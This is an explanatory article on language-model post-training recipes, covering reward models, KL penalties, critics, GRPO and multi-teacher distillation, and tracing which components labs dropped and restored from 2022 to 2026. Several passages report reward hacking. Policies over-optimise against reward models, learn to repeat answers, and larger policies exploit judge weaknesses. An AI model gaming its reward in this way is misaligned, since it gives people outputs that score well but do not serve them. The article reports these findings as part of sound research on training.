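# Why alignment labs bring back components that simpler training methods removed

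## What a post-training recipe contains

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. A pretrained model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with more questions about capitals. Developers use post-training to make such a model useful, safe or better at particular tasks. A lab's recipe is the ordered set of stages, data and algorithms it uses to do this.

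Since 2022, labs have repeatedly removed parts of the recipe and later brought several of them back. In June 2026, for instance, the makers of the language model GLM-5.2 returned to a trained critic, which many recipes had dropped, for long agent tasks. Why a lab removes a part and later restores it depends on what the part did and what resources it required.

Most later recipes are departures from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on its pretrained model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three stages:

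1. Supervised training. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. The team trained a second model, the reward model, to turn those judgements into a score for any finished response.
3. Reinforcement learning. On 31,000 prompts with no human labels, the model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) shifted the model towards responses that scored well.

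The model being trained is usually called the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next token. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training.

The recipe worked very well for the little compute it used. Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to answers from plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day), while the supervised stage took 4.9 and the PPO stage took 60.

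### Human labels and the supervised stage

Human labels supply the information about what people want, but they are slow and expensive to collect. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, used thousands of labeller hours for a single narrow task. InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test.

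Labels fail when the labellers disagree or mean something different by "good" than the researchers do. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, the team had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so much of the disagreement never showed up in the data. Stiennon and colleagues kept in close touch with their labellers because an earlier project had produced summaries that labellers rated highly but researchers thought were poor.

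The supervised stage teaches the policy to answer in the right format, so that the responses it samples later are worth comparing. It also supplies the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy that the last stage uses to measure how far the policy has moved. The supervised stage takes little compute, but people have to write the demonstrations.

Stiennon and colleagues point out that training on demonstrations penalises an invented fact no differently from a harmless choice between synonyms, and that it pushes the policy to reproduce bad demonstrations along with good ones. In their experiments, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times larger.

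The right point to stop training is also not obvious. InstructGPT's supervised models began to overfit after one pass through the data, judging by their loss on held-out examples. But the team trained them for 16 passes because reward scores and human ratings kept improving.

### The reward model

InstructGPT's last stage used 256,000 rollouts, far too many for 40 people to judge during training, so a reward model scored them. The reward model is a language model whose final layer produces one number instead of a choice of next token.

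Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. The formula assigns each response a score *r* and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

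loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the reward model scores the human's choice 3 points above the other response, the loss is about 0.05. If it scores the choice 3 points below, the loss is about 3.05. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model ranks wrongly. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert treats Bradley-Terry as a convenient approximation that worked in early projects and remained in use.

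Ranking nine responses to a prompt yields 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap heavily. When the InstructGPT team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. They also used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, because a 175-billion-parameter reward model was unstable to train and PPO would have needed much more compute with it.

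A reward model is a fairly loose proxy for its labellers. In a test with several groups of InstructGPT labellers, reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of people whose labels they had trained on and about 70% of the choices of other labellers. Some errors are systematic. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries by making small edits. When the improved version was also shorter, other people picked it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

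Reinforcement learning then searches for responses that score well, including those that the reward model scores highly by mistake. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies, each optimised more strongly against the same reward model. Human ratings rose at first and then fell, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preference. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

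### The reference model and the KL penalty

One defence is to charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The last stage of the recipe maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the frozen reference model, a measure of how much their probabilities differ. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the policy's own responses. The setting β determines how heavily the divergence is penalized.

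InstructGPT used β = 0.02. If training makes a response 100 times more likely, the penalty lowers its reward by 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09 points. That is small for one response, but the penalty grows as the policy concentrates on a few responses.

The penalty goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with this kind of training, which used it to stop the policy from drifting too far. Stiennon and colleagues use it both to keep the policy's answers varied and to keep them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The penalty requires keeping a second copy of the model in memory, running that copy on every response, and setting one more hyperparameter.

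β is hard to choose because the policy over-optimises the reward if it is too low and hardly learns if it is too high. The InstructGPT team also found that PPO made the model worse at several public language benchmarks. Raising β lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on the two benchmarks they used for testing. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into each update helped, but it added another setting to control the mix.

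KL divergence from the reference model is also a poor way to compare how much optimisation different methods have applied. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that it tracked the amount of optimisation well within any one method, but that different methods reached the same gain at very different KL divergences.

### Sampling, the value function and the advantage

PPO learns from on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the current version of the policy. The model therefore gets feedback on the errors it currently makes, whereas a model that only copies demonstrations gets no practice at recovering from its own errors.

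Sampling responses during training takes time. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) timed PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with a memory-saving technique. Each sample took 18.75 seconds, of which inference, including writing the response, took 17.23 and updating the models took 1.52. Sampling also gives the policy many chances to find a flaw in the reward model. In the same paper, policies trained on questions from the website Stack Exchange often learned to repeat their answers.

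A sampled response gets a single score at the end, after perhaps hundreds of tokens. The raw score is a poor guide to how the policy should change. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.8 is a poor result on an easy prompt where the policy usually gets 0.9, while 0.3 is a good result on a hard prompt where it usually gets 0.1.

The value function, or critic, supplies the missing expectation. It is a model that predicts, partway through a rollout, the reward with which the rollout will end. The advantage is the difference:

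advantage = reward − predicted value

In the example, the first response has an advantage of −0.1 and the second has +0.2, so training discourages the first even though it scored higher. Subtracting the predicted value, which serves as a baseline, removes much of the noise from the updates without changing their average direction.

PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit. In InstructGPT the limit was 20%, so once a token's probability had moved that far in the rewarded direction, moving it further in the same step did not improve PPO's objective.

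Because the critic makes a prediction at every token, it can also help locate a mistake. If the predicted reward falls from 0.7 to 0.3 when the policy writes a certain line, that line probably contains the mistake. PPO normally uses a formula based on these token-to-token changes, called generalised advantage estimation.

The critic and the reward model are easy to confuse because both are language models that output a number, and InstructGPT's critic began as a copy of its reward model. The reward model scores a finished response and stays frozen during PPO, while the critic predicts that score before the response is finished. The correct prediction depends on what the policy will write next, so the critic has to keep training as the policy changes.

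So the critic needs its own training, and a critic that forecasts badly gives misleading advantages. Stiennon and colleagues kept its parameters separate from the policy's because, in a shared network, the critic's early updates partly destroyed what the policy had learned in pretraining. Santacroce and colleagues tried to save memory by using a single set of trainable weights for both jobs. With GPT-4 as the judge, this version had an average win rate of 46.5%, compared with 55.5% for the version with two sets.

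### What the critic costs in memory

PPO in its usual form keeps four models available at once: the policy, critic, reference model and reward model. The policy and critic are trained, so they take up far more memory than the other two, which stay frozen.

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a paper on fitting large models into limited memory, calculates the memory needed to train with Adam, the optimiser that InstructGPT also used. In mixed precision, each parameter needs 2 bytes for the weight and 2 for its gradient, both in a 16-bit format. Adam also keeps three numbers in a 32-bit format, at 4 bytes each: a precise copy of the weight, a running average of its gradients, and a running average of their squares. The total is 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this count. A frozen model needs only its weights, at 2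 bytes per parameter.

For four models of 7 billion parameters each, the sum is:

| Model | State during PPO | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Learning | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic | Learning | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference model | Frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | Frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | | 252 GB |

Dropping the critic cuts the total by 44%, to 140 GB. Dropping the reward model saves under 6%, so labs short of hardware had more reason to drop the critic. A lab would need at least four processors with 80 GB of memory each to hold all four models, and at least two without the critic.

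The sum leaves out activations (the intermediate results that training stores) and other working memory, which can be large. Santacroce and colleagues, who count activations, put PPO at more than three times the memory of supervised training, while the model states alone come to 2.25 times. The sum also treats memory as one pool. ZeRO can split that memory across many processors, which reduces the amount each one holds but doesn't change the critic's share of the total.

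The most important assumption is that the critic is as large as the policy. Stiennon and colleagues made them the same size, but InstructGPT paired a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter critic. By the same arithmetic, that policy needs 2,800 GB and the critic 96 GB, so dropping the critic would have saved little memory.

Engineers can also shrink the critic without removing it. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) loaded one full base model and represented the other three models as adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to it. Saving memory is a strong reason to remove the critic if a lab trains every weight of a full-sized one, and a much weaker reason otherwise. Saving time is an even weaker reason. In the run that Santacroce and colleagues timed, updates to the policy and the critic combined took about 8% of the time spent on each sample.

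### Three meanings of "simpler"

When researchers call a new method simpler, they may mean that it keeps fewer models in memory (by dropping the critic, for example), has fewer stages (by skipping the supervised stage), or has fewer settings to tune (by removing the KL penalty and its coefficient β). Removing the KL penalty also frees the memory that held the reference model.

A recipe also includes settings, which are easy to overlook. InstructGPT's PPO stage needed values for β, the weight on pretraining text, the limit on each update, the batch size, and separate learning rates for the policy and critic, among others. These values have to work together, and a team may need many training runs to check that they do.

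A method that is simpler in one of the three senses is often not simpler in another. Santacroce and colleagues merged the trainable weights of PPO's policy and critic. This version had fewer parts than the alternative, but it was so unstable that they needed several attempts to find workable settings. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the critic with the average reward of several rollouts for the same prompt. This removes a model, but it requires repeated sampling, which is the slow part of the process, and the number of rollouts per prompt is another setting to choose.

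*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the recipe for Llama 3, which Meta released in July 2024, as complex but built from simpler optimisers. Meta did not use PPO, so it needed no critic. In each of six rounds, the team trained a reward model, sampled several responses per prompt, ran supervised training on the best ones, and finished with DPO. Each new round started from the best models so far.

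## What was removed and what came back, 2022 to 2026

InstructGPT had six parts that labs later dropped at one time or another: human preference labels, a supervised stage, a reward model, a critic, a KL penalty and on-policy sampling. The table below tracks those parts through sixteen public recipes from March 2022 to June 2026.

The sources vary in detail. Four labs describe their own post-training in detail: the Chinese companies Xiaomi, in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Z.ai, in *GLM-5* (2026), and DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and the American chipmaker NVIDIA, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Microsoft AI outlines its own in *MAI-Thinking-1*. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on agent tasks.

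The sources for most other rows are the survey by Lambert and Timbers and the accompanying recorded discussion, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. The survey gives each recipe only a few lines, based on slides that Lambert made with AI assistance. It is good evidence of which stages a lab ran and in what order, but it often leaves out details such as the KL penalty.

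In the table, "not stated" means the lab's account of its post-training does not mention the point. "Open" means the evidence used for the row does not settle the point, though the lab's own report may well settle it. "With lag" means rollouts can come from a slightly older version of the policy, because the lab generates them while training continues.

| Recipe | Human preference labels | Supervised stage | Reward model or learned judge | Critic | KL penalty | On-policy sampling |
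|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, Mar 2022) | Yes | Yes | Reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 2 (Meta, Jul 2023) | Yes, 1.4 million pairs | Yes | Two reward models | Yes (PPO) | Open | Yes |
| Llama 3 (Meta, Jul 2024) | Yes, on a similar scale | Yes, every round | Reward model, as a filter | No | Open | Once per round |
| Tülu 3 (Ai2, Nov 2024) | None bought | Yes | Program checks answers | Open | Open | Yes, in last stage |
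| DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) | Open | Yes | Open | No | Open | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Jan 2025) | Open | Yes, after a trial without | Open | No | Open | Yes |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2, Dec 2025) | Synthetic pairs | Yes | Program checks answers | Open | Open | Yes, in last stage |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Dec 2025) | Open | Yes | Open | No | Open | Yes |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi, Jan 2026) | Not stated | Yes | Judge with rubrics | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
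| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, Jan 2026) | Open | Yes, text only | Open | Open | Open | Yes |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai, Feb 2026) | Not stated | Yes | Reward models and generative judges | No | Removed | Yes, with lag for agents |
| DeepSeek-V4 (Apr 2026) | A few annotations | Yes | Generative judge | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA, 2026) | Open | Yes | Generative judge | No | Open | Yes, with lag |
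| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA, Jun 2026) | Open | Yes | Generative judge | No | Open | Yes, with lag |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft, Jun 2026) | Preference signals, form open | After specialist training | Open | Open | Open | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, Jun 2026) | Open | Open | Open | Yes, for agent tasks | None in published objective | Yes, with lag |

A lab may use a component without mentioning it. DeepSeek never describes a KL penalty in its account of V4, but it mentions compressing the weights of its "reference models", the kind of frozen copy that such a penalty needs. Xiaomi does not name the algorithm that trained its specialist models, and it mentions GRPO only as an example in a formula for the final stage. The KL column has firm entries for only three of the sixteen recipes, too few to show a trend.

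The table also overrepresents labs that publish. OpenAI's only entry is from 2022, and Anthropic and Google have none. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* that all the frontier labs still relied on human data for parts of their training and evaluation. How much human data they use now, and for what, is mostly unknown.

### 2022 to 2024: more rounds, then fewer models

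Alignment training became more complex before it became simpler. For Llama 2, Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and ran several rounds of reinforcement learning. In each round, it sampled responses, kept the highest-scoring ones (rejection sampling), and then ran PPO.

Llama 2 used 1.4 million human preference pairs. Interconnects puts the price of one human preference judgement at $5 to $20, so the pairs would have cost between $7 million and $28 million. AI feedback, at less than a cent per sample, would have cost under $14,000. Lambert's rough estimate for all of Llama 2's post-training is $10 million to $20 million, so Meta probably paid near the low end of the $5 to $20 range.

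In training Llama 3, Meta dropped PPO and its critic. The policy still generated new responses at the start of each round, but no longer during the updates that followed.

Tülu 3, from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, went further in November 2024. Its three stages were supervised training, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer instead of a learned reward model. Ai2 bought no human data. Lambert, who worked on the project, recalls that the team was trying to beat Llama 3's results with a much simpler process. But in the last stage, Ai2 had the policy sample its own responses again, which Meta had stopped doing.

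DeepSeek-V3 followed a month later with a similar recipe and more compute. It used supervised training, then reinforcement learning with GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced earlier that year. GRPO made large-scale reinforcement learning possible without a critic, and most of the later recipes in the table also omitted the critic.

### 2025 and 2026: large-scale reinforcement learning and specialists

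In January 2025 DeepSeek made reinforcement learning the main part of post-training. It trained a trial model, R1-Zero, with no supervised stage, then put a supervised stage back at the start for R1. R1's training continued with reinforcement learning on reasoning, more supervised training on filtered samples, and a final round of reinforcement learning.

After R1, DPO mostly disappeared from the leading recipes. Timbers says in the Interconnects discussion that labs instead began to feed preferences into the reward during reinforcement learning. Ai2 still used DPO for Olmo 3, with synthetic preference pairs built from the outputs of larger and smaller models of the same family.

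Feeding preferences into the reward requires something to judge them, and by 2026 this was often a generative reward model, which can reason about a response before scoring it. Four labs in the table describe judges of roughly this kind:

- Xiaomi has a language model grade helpfulness and safety against detailed rubrics, which are written lists of criteria.
- Z.ai mixes fixed rules, ordinary reward models and generative ones. It finds that ordinary reward models give steadier scores but are easier for the policy to exploit.
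- DeepSeek dropped ordinary reward models for V4 and has the policy act as its own judge, with reinforcement learning to improve its judging.
- NVIDIA found that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in its reward models, so it built a new judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself.

NVIDIA also kept reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older practice of training against a model of people's preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a supervised stage, then reinforcement learning in many environments at once, then RLHF. Nemotron 3 Super had a longer sequence of three rounds of RLVR, one round of reinforcement learning on software engineering, and a final RLHF stage. Timbers notes that such stages were no longer popular by then, and that NVIDIA reported large gains from this one.

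Z.ai's recipes for GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 are the clearest example in the record of a lab removing a component and later bringing it back. For GLM-5, in February 2026, Z.ai ran supervised training followed by three stages of reinforcement learning, on reasoning, agent tasks and general use. It used group averages in place of a critic and removed the KL penalty. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Hou and colleagues report that its agent training included a method with a trained critic and one rollout per prompt. The lead authors did the work as interns at Z.ai.

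A separate account, *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, confirms that Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO and switched to PPO with a critic because the new tasks were long. Z.ai kept the change for at least one more release, scaling up the same recipe for GLM-5.3 in August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. SiliconANGLE also lists the single-rollout method among the foundations of that model's training.

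### Which removals labs presented as simplifications

Few of the labs gave simplicity as their reason for dropping a component. Z.ai removed the KL penalty so that reinforcement learning would progress faster. DeepSeek said it moved away from ordinary reward models because the new judge scored more robustly and needed very few human annotations.

Z.ai used the word "simpler" for a smaller change in GLM-5. When training runs alongside sampling, the policy may change several times while it generates one long response. Standard methods correct for this with a saved copy of the older policy. Z.ai dropped that copy and used the token probabilities recorded during sampling instead, which saves memory and computation but introduces some bias. Hou and colleagues kept this simplification in the method that brought back the critic, so the critic made the GLM-5.2 recipe more complex, but the recipe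 still did without the saved copy.

Microsoft's report on MAI-Thinking-1 lists "simplicity is sustainable" among three design rules, and Microsoft began reinforcement learning with a model that had not been trained on reasoning traces, which are worked examples of step-by-step thinking. The full recipe is still fairly elaborate. Microsoft trained three specialist models, combined them through supervised training on their outputs, and finished with another run of reinforcement learning.

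The description of Llama 3 and Tülu 3 as "simple" comes from Lambert and Timbers's survey. Lambert helped make Tülu 3, so he is partly describing his own work there. Meta's recipe was expensive even with simpler optimisers. Lambert estimates that post-training Llama 3.1 cost over $50 million and took a team of about 200 people.

### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Labs were also adding parts that InstructGPT never had. The most important is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Xiaomi introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026. A lab first trains several specialist models separately, for example in mathematics, coding and web search. A single general model, the student, then writes its own responses, and for each one the specialist in that subject acts as the teacher. For every token the student wrote, training compares how likely the two models thought it was:

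advantage = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student gave a token a 30% chance. If the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is ln 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. At 6%, the advantage is about −1.61 and training makes the token less likely. Averaged over the student's responses, the advantage is the negative of the KL divergence between student and teacher. The mathematics is the same as for the KL penalty, but the policy moves towards a specialist instead of staying near its starting point.

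*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the method as a one-line change to GRPO that replaces the group-based advantage with this formula. The method needs no critic or group of rollouts, because the teacher supplies a comparison at every token. Z.ai, in a related stage of GLM-5, and NVIDIA both use one rollout per prompt, and NVIDIA found no benefit from using more.

The method addresses a problem with training one model on everything at once. Xiaomi describes a see-saw in which improving one skill makes others worse. NVIDIA adds that as the number of subjects grows, each one gets only a few examples in any training batch.

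Xiaomi's results were good but uneven. Xiaomi tested the student on twelve benchmarks, and on seven the best teacher was a separate specialist. The student beat that specialist on five of the seven, mostly by less than a point. On the mathematics contest AIME 2025, the student rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, against 93.9% for the teacher. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, it reached only 45.4%, against 51.7% for the teacher. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

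DeepSeek and NVIDIA each scaled the method up to more than ten teachers. DeepSeek used it to replace the mixed reinforcement learning run that had completed V3.2's training. DeepSeek also compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because comparing only the token the student chose gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. NVIDIA runs the process twice and trains some new teachers from the improved student before the second round.

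This makes the recipe much larger. Each specialist needs its own training, often both supervised learning and reinforcement learning, so a lab with ten teachers runs roughly ten older recipes before combining the teachers. They also have to be compatible. NVIDIA reports, in a passage Lambert reads out in the discussion, that teachers from very different training pipelines did not combine well.

Other labs have also adopted the method. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) places two more models, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2, in the same family, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a version with four teachers. But Microsoft did not use it for MAI-Thinking-1, and Lambert and Timbers found no mention of it for Kimi K2.5. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA put only the Super model through this stage.

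### Counting the returns

Whether a part has "come back" depends on how much it can change and still count as the same part. For each part that InstructGPT used and a later public recipe or trial model omitted, the count here is based on what does that part's job in recipes since then.

- **Same form:** the part takes the same kind of input and gives the same kind of output as before, even if labs train it differently.
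- **Changed form:** it is recognisably the same part, but its input or output is different.
- **Job done by another part:** something of a different kind has taken over at least some of the work.

The first two outcomes count as returns. Each of the six parts gets one code, based on its best-documented case.

| Part | Recipe without it | What does the job later | Code | Who made the later change |
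|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy sampling | Llama 3, within each round | Sampling during RLVR in Tülu 3 | Same form | Another lab |
| Supervised stage | R1-Zero | Supervised stage in R1 | Same form | The same lab |
| Critic | GLM-5 | Critic in GLM-5.2 | Same form | The same lab |
| Reward model | Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 | Generative judges in four labs' recipes | Changed form | Other labs |
| KL penalty | GLM-5 | Distillation from earlier checkpoints | Another part | The same lab |
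| Human preference labels | Tülu 3 | AI feedback and judges with rubrics | Another part | Many labs |

Four of the six removed components came back, three in the same form and one in a changed form. In the other two cases, another component performs the removed one's function.

Some of these codes are debatable. Z.ai still uses ordinary reward models alongside generative ones, so the reward model could also be coded as returning in its old form. NVIDIA may have reversed its own decision, since Lambert recalls that it used DPO for its smaller Nemotron models before introducing RLHF with the Nemotron 3 series.

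The KL penalty is the hardest component to classify as returned or not. After GLM-5's last stage of reinforcement learning, Z.ai trained the model to match its own earlier checkpoints, to recover skills it had lost in training. This stage uses the same formula as multi-teacher distillation, and it repairs some of the damage from drift afterwards, whereas a KL penalty limits drift as it happens. NVIDIA comes closer to the original penalty with Nemotron 3.5 Super, where a "self-anchor" makes up 10% of the distillation mix, and Xiaomi uses a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers for MiMo-V2.5. Neither lab is known to have dropped the KL penalty first, so these do not count as returns.

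DeepSeek still collects a small number of human annotations for V4. Z.ai also uses human data, but as examples of good style rather than as preference labels. It has GLM-5 learn from responses written by human experts, because training only on model-written text tended to produce verbose and formulaic answers.

None of the six codes depends on a research paper alone, but researchers kept working on critics while most labs did without them. Hou and colleagues test their method against VAPO, a critic-based method from 2025. In October 2026, *Li²SAO* proposed a compromise in which training starts with group comparisons and switches to single rollouts once the critic's predictions are good enough. No released model is known to use it.

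Under a stricter rule, a return would count only if a lab released a finished model without a component and later restored that component itself, in its old form. Only the critic in GLM-5.2 would qualify. R1-Zero would not because, as Lambert and Timbers describe it, DeepSeek used it to prepare the training of R1 and not as a separate product. Sampling would not because Meta removed it and a different lab, Ai2, restored it.

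## The view that longer tasks made the value function worth its cost again

One explanation for Z.ai's return to a critic is that labs were right to drop it when tasks were short, but longer tasks made it worth the memory it uses. When a rollout was a single short answer, a lab could sample a few more answers to the same prompt and use their average reward as the expected reward. By 2026, a rollout could be a coding agent's run of several hundred turns. Sampling a group of these runs is slow, and a single score at the end gives little information about which turns mattered. A critic can instead predict the reward partway through a run.

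Most of the people who argue this are building critics themselves. Hou and colleagues, whose method trained GLM-5.2, argue that group comparison doesn't suit agent training. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) of the French company Mistral AI expect critics to help even more on long agent tasks than on the shorter ones they tested.

Critics also get harder to train as rollouts get longer, so this view needs evidence both that longer rollouts made group averages worse and that someone solved this problem with critics.

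### Why labs dropped the critic

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*. They removed the critic because a full-sized one requires additional memory and computation, and because the reward normally arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic to predict accurately at every earlier token.

GRPO scores each rollout against the others sampled for the same prompt:

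advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. If the model took a wrong turn in the first rollout and later corrected it, training reinforces the wrong turn as strongly as the correction. If the second rollout failed because of one mistake, training discourages its good steps along with the mistake. If all four rollouts had earned 1, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would provide no training signal.

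In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued more generally that PPO was developed for policies that start from nothing and receive very noisy updates, whereas a language model is already competent when reinforcement learning begins. They proposed treating the whole response as one action and comparing its reward with the average of the other rollouts in the group. In the example above, each success gets +0.67 because the other rollouts average 1/3, and each failure gets −0.67 because the others average 2/3. This simpler method beat PPO on summarisation and dialogue, where responses are short.

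A group average is a rough estimate, but it is good enough for such tasks. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that if the policy solves a prompt half the time, the average of the other seven rollouts in a group of eight has a standard error of 0.19. Doubling the group to sixteen reduces the error to 0.13 but halves the number of different prompts in a batch of fixed size.

The improved estimate also applies only to the start of the response. This hardly matters for a two-sentence summary, but in a longer task the chance of success can change along the way. An agent that starts with a 50% chance might have a 95% chance after it finds the bug, or a 5% chance after it deletes the wrong file, but the group average stays at 50%.

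### Bootstrapping, and how a poor critic misleads training

A critic can follow those changes, at least in principle. PPO's usual formula, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), starts from the change in predicted reward at each step:

δ(t) = r(t) + γ × V(t+1) − V(t)

Here V(t) is the critic's prediction before step t, and r(t) is any reward received at that step, which is zero until the end. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, but language-model training normally sets it to 1. GAE then adds up the current change and the later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor λ each time:

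A(t) = δ(t) + γλ × δ(t+1) + (γλ)² × δ(t+2) + …

For example, suppose a three-step run gets a reward of 0 because it fails. The critic predicts 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after a good first step and 0.4 after a bad second one.

| Step | Prediction before it | Change, δ | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
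| 3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With λ = 0, training rewards the good first step even though the run failed, because it uses the critic's next prediction instead of the real outcome. This is called bootstrapping. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus the current prediction.

Bootstrapping depends on the critic's predictions being accurate. If the critic had wrongly predicted 0.2 after the first step, the λ = 0 advantage for that step would be −0.3, and training would discourage a good move. The λ = 1 advantage would still be −0.5. A bad critic can push the policy the wrong way when λ is below 1, but at λ = 1 it makes the updates noisier and leaves their average direction correct.

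Longer responses make training much more sensitive to the choice of λ, because the weight on the final reward shrinks with each token of distance from the end. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has about 0.6% of its full weight for a token 100 places before the end, so that token's advantage consists almost entirely of the critic's estimates. For responses of 8,192 tokens, Venkatraman and colleagues tried λ = 0.999888, which leaves about 40% of the weight at the first token. This small reduction from 1 clearly raised the reward on a set of reasoning puzzles, in two runs per setting. They point out that several earlier studies had compared 1 only with much lower values, which give the final reward almost no weight for most tokens in responses that long.

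In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how badly ordinary critics estimate value. They stopped responses at fixed points, had the policy finish each one many times, and used the share of successes as an estimate of the true value at that point. They then checked whether the critic's predictions moved in the same direction as these estimates from one point to the next. The directions matched 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance. In one response, the model went from a correct step to the false claim that an equation had only one solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

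Their repair changes how the critic builds its prediction. When the reward is either 0 or 1, the value is a probability of success, and each new token changes the log-odds of success by

log [P(token | success) / P(token | failure)]

A token that is twice as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones doubles the odds of success, for instance raising the probability from 50% to 67%. The TPPO critic therefore outputs a number at every token and adds up these numbers, instead of making a fresh prediction each time.

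Compared with ordinary PPO, the change raised combined math scores by 7.0 points on a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points on an 8-billion-parameter one. But in a test with the policy held fixed, the modified critic predicted the direction of change correctly only 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. These results suggest that critics are still very bad at locating the step that went wrong, which is the usual reason given for using them on long tasks. Training seems to benefit from them for some other reason, perhaps just a better estimate of the overall chance of success.

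### ByteDance worked on both designs at once

GRPO became the standard method after DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning already ran to thousands of tokens, so labs did not simply drop the critic for short answers and bring it back for long ones. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the move away from critics as "largely pragmatic" and gives their failure on long reasoning as one of the causes, so for many labs length was a reason to drop the critic.

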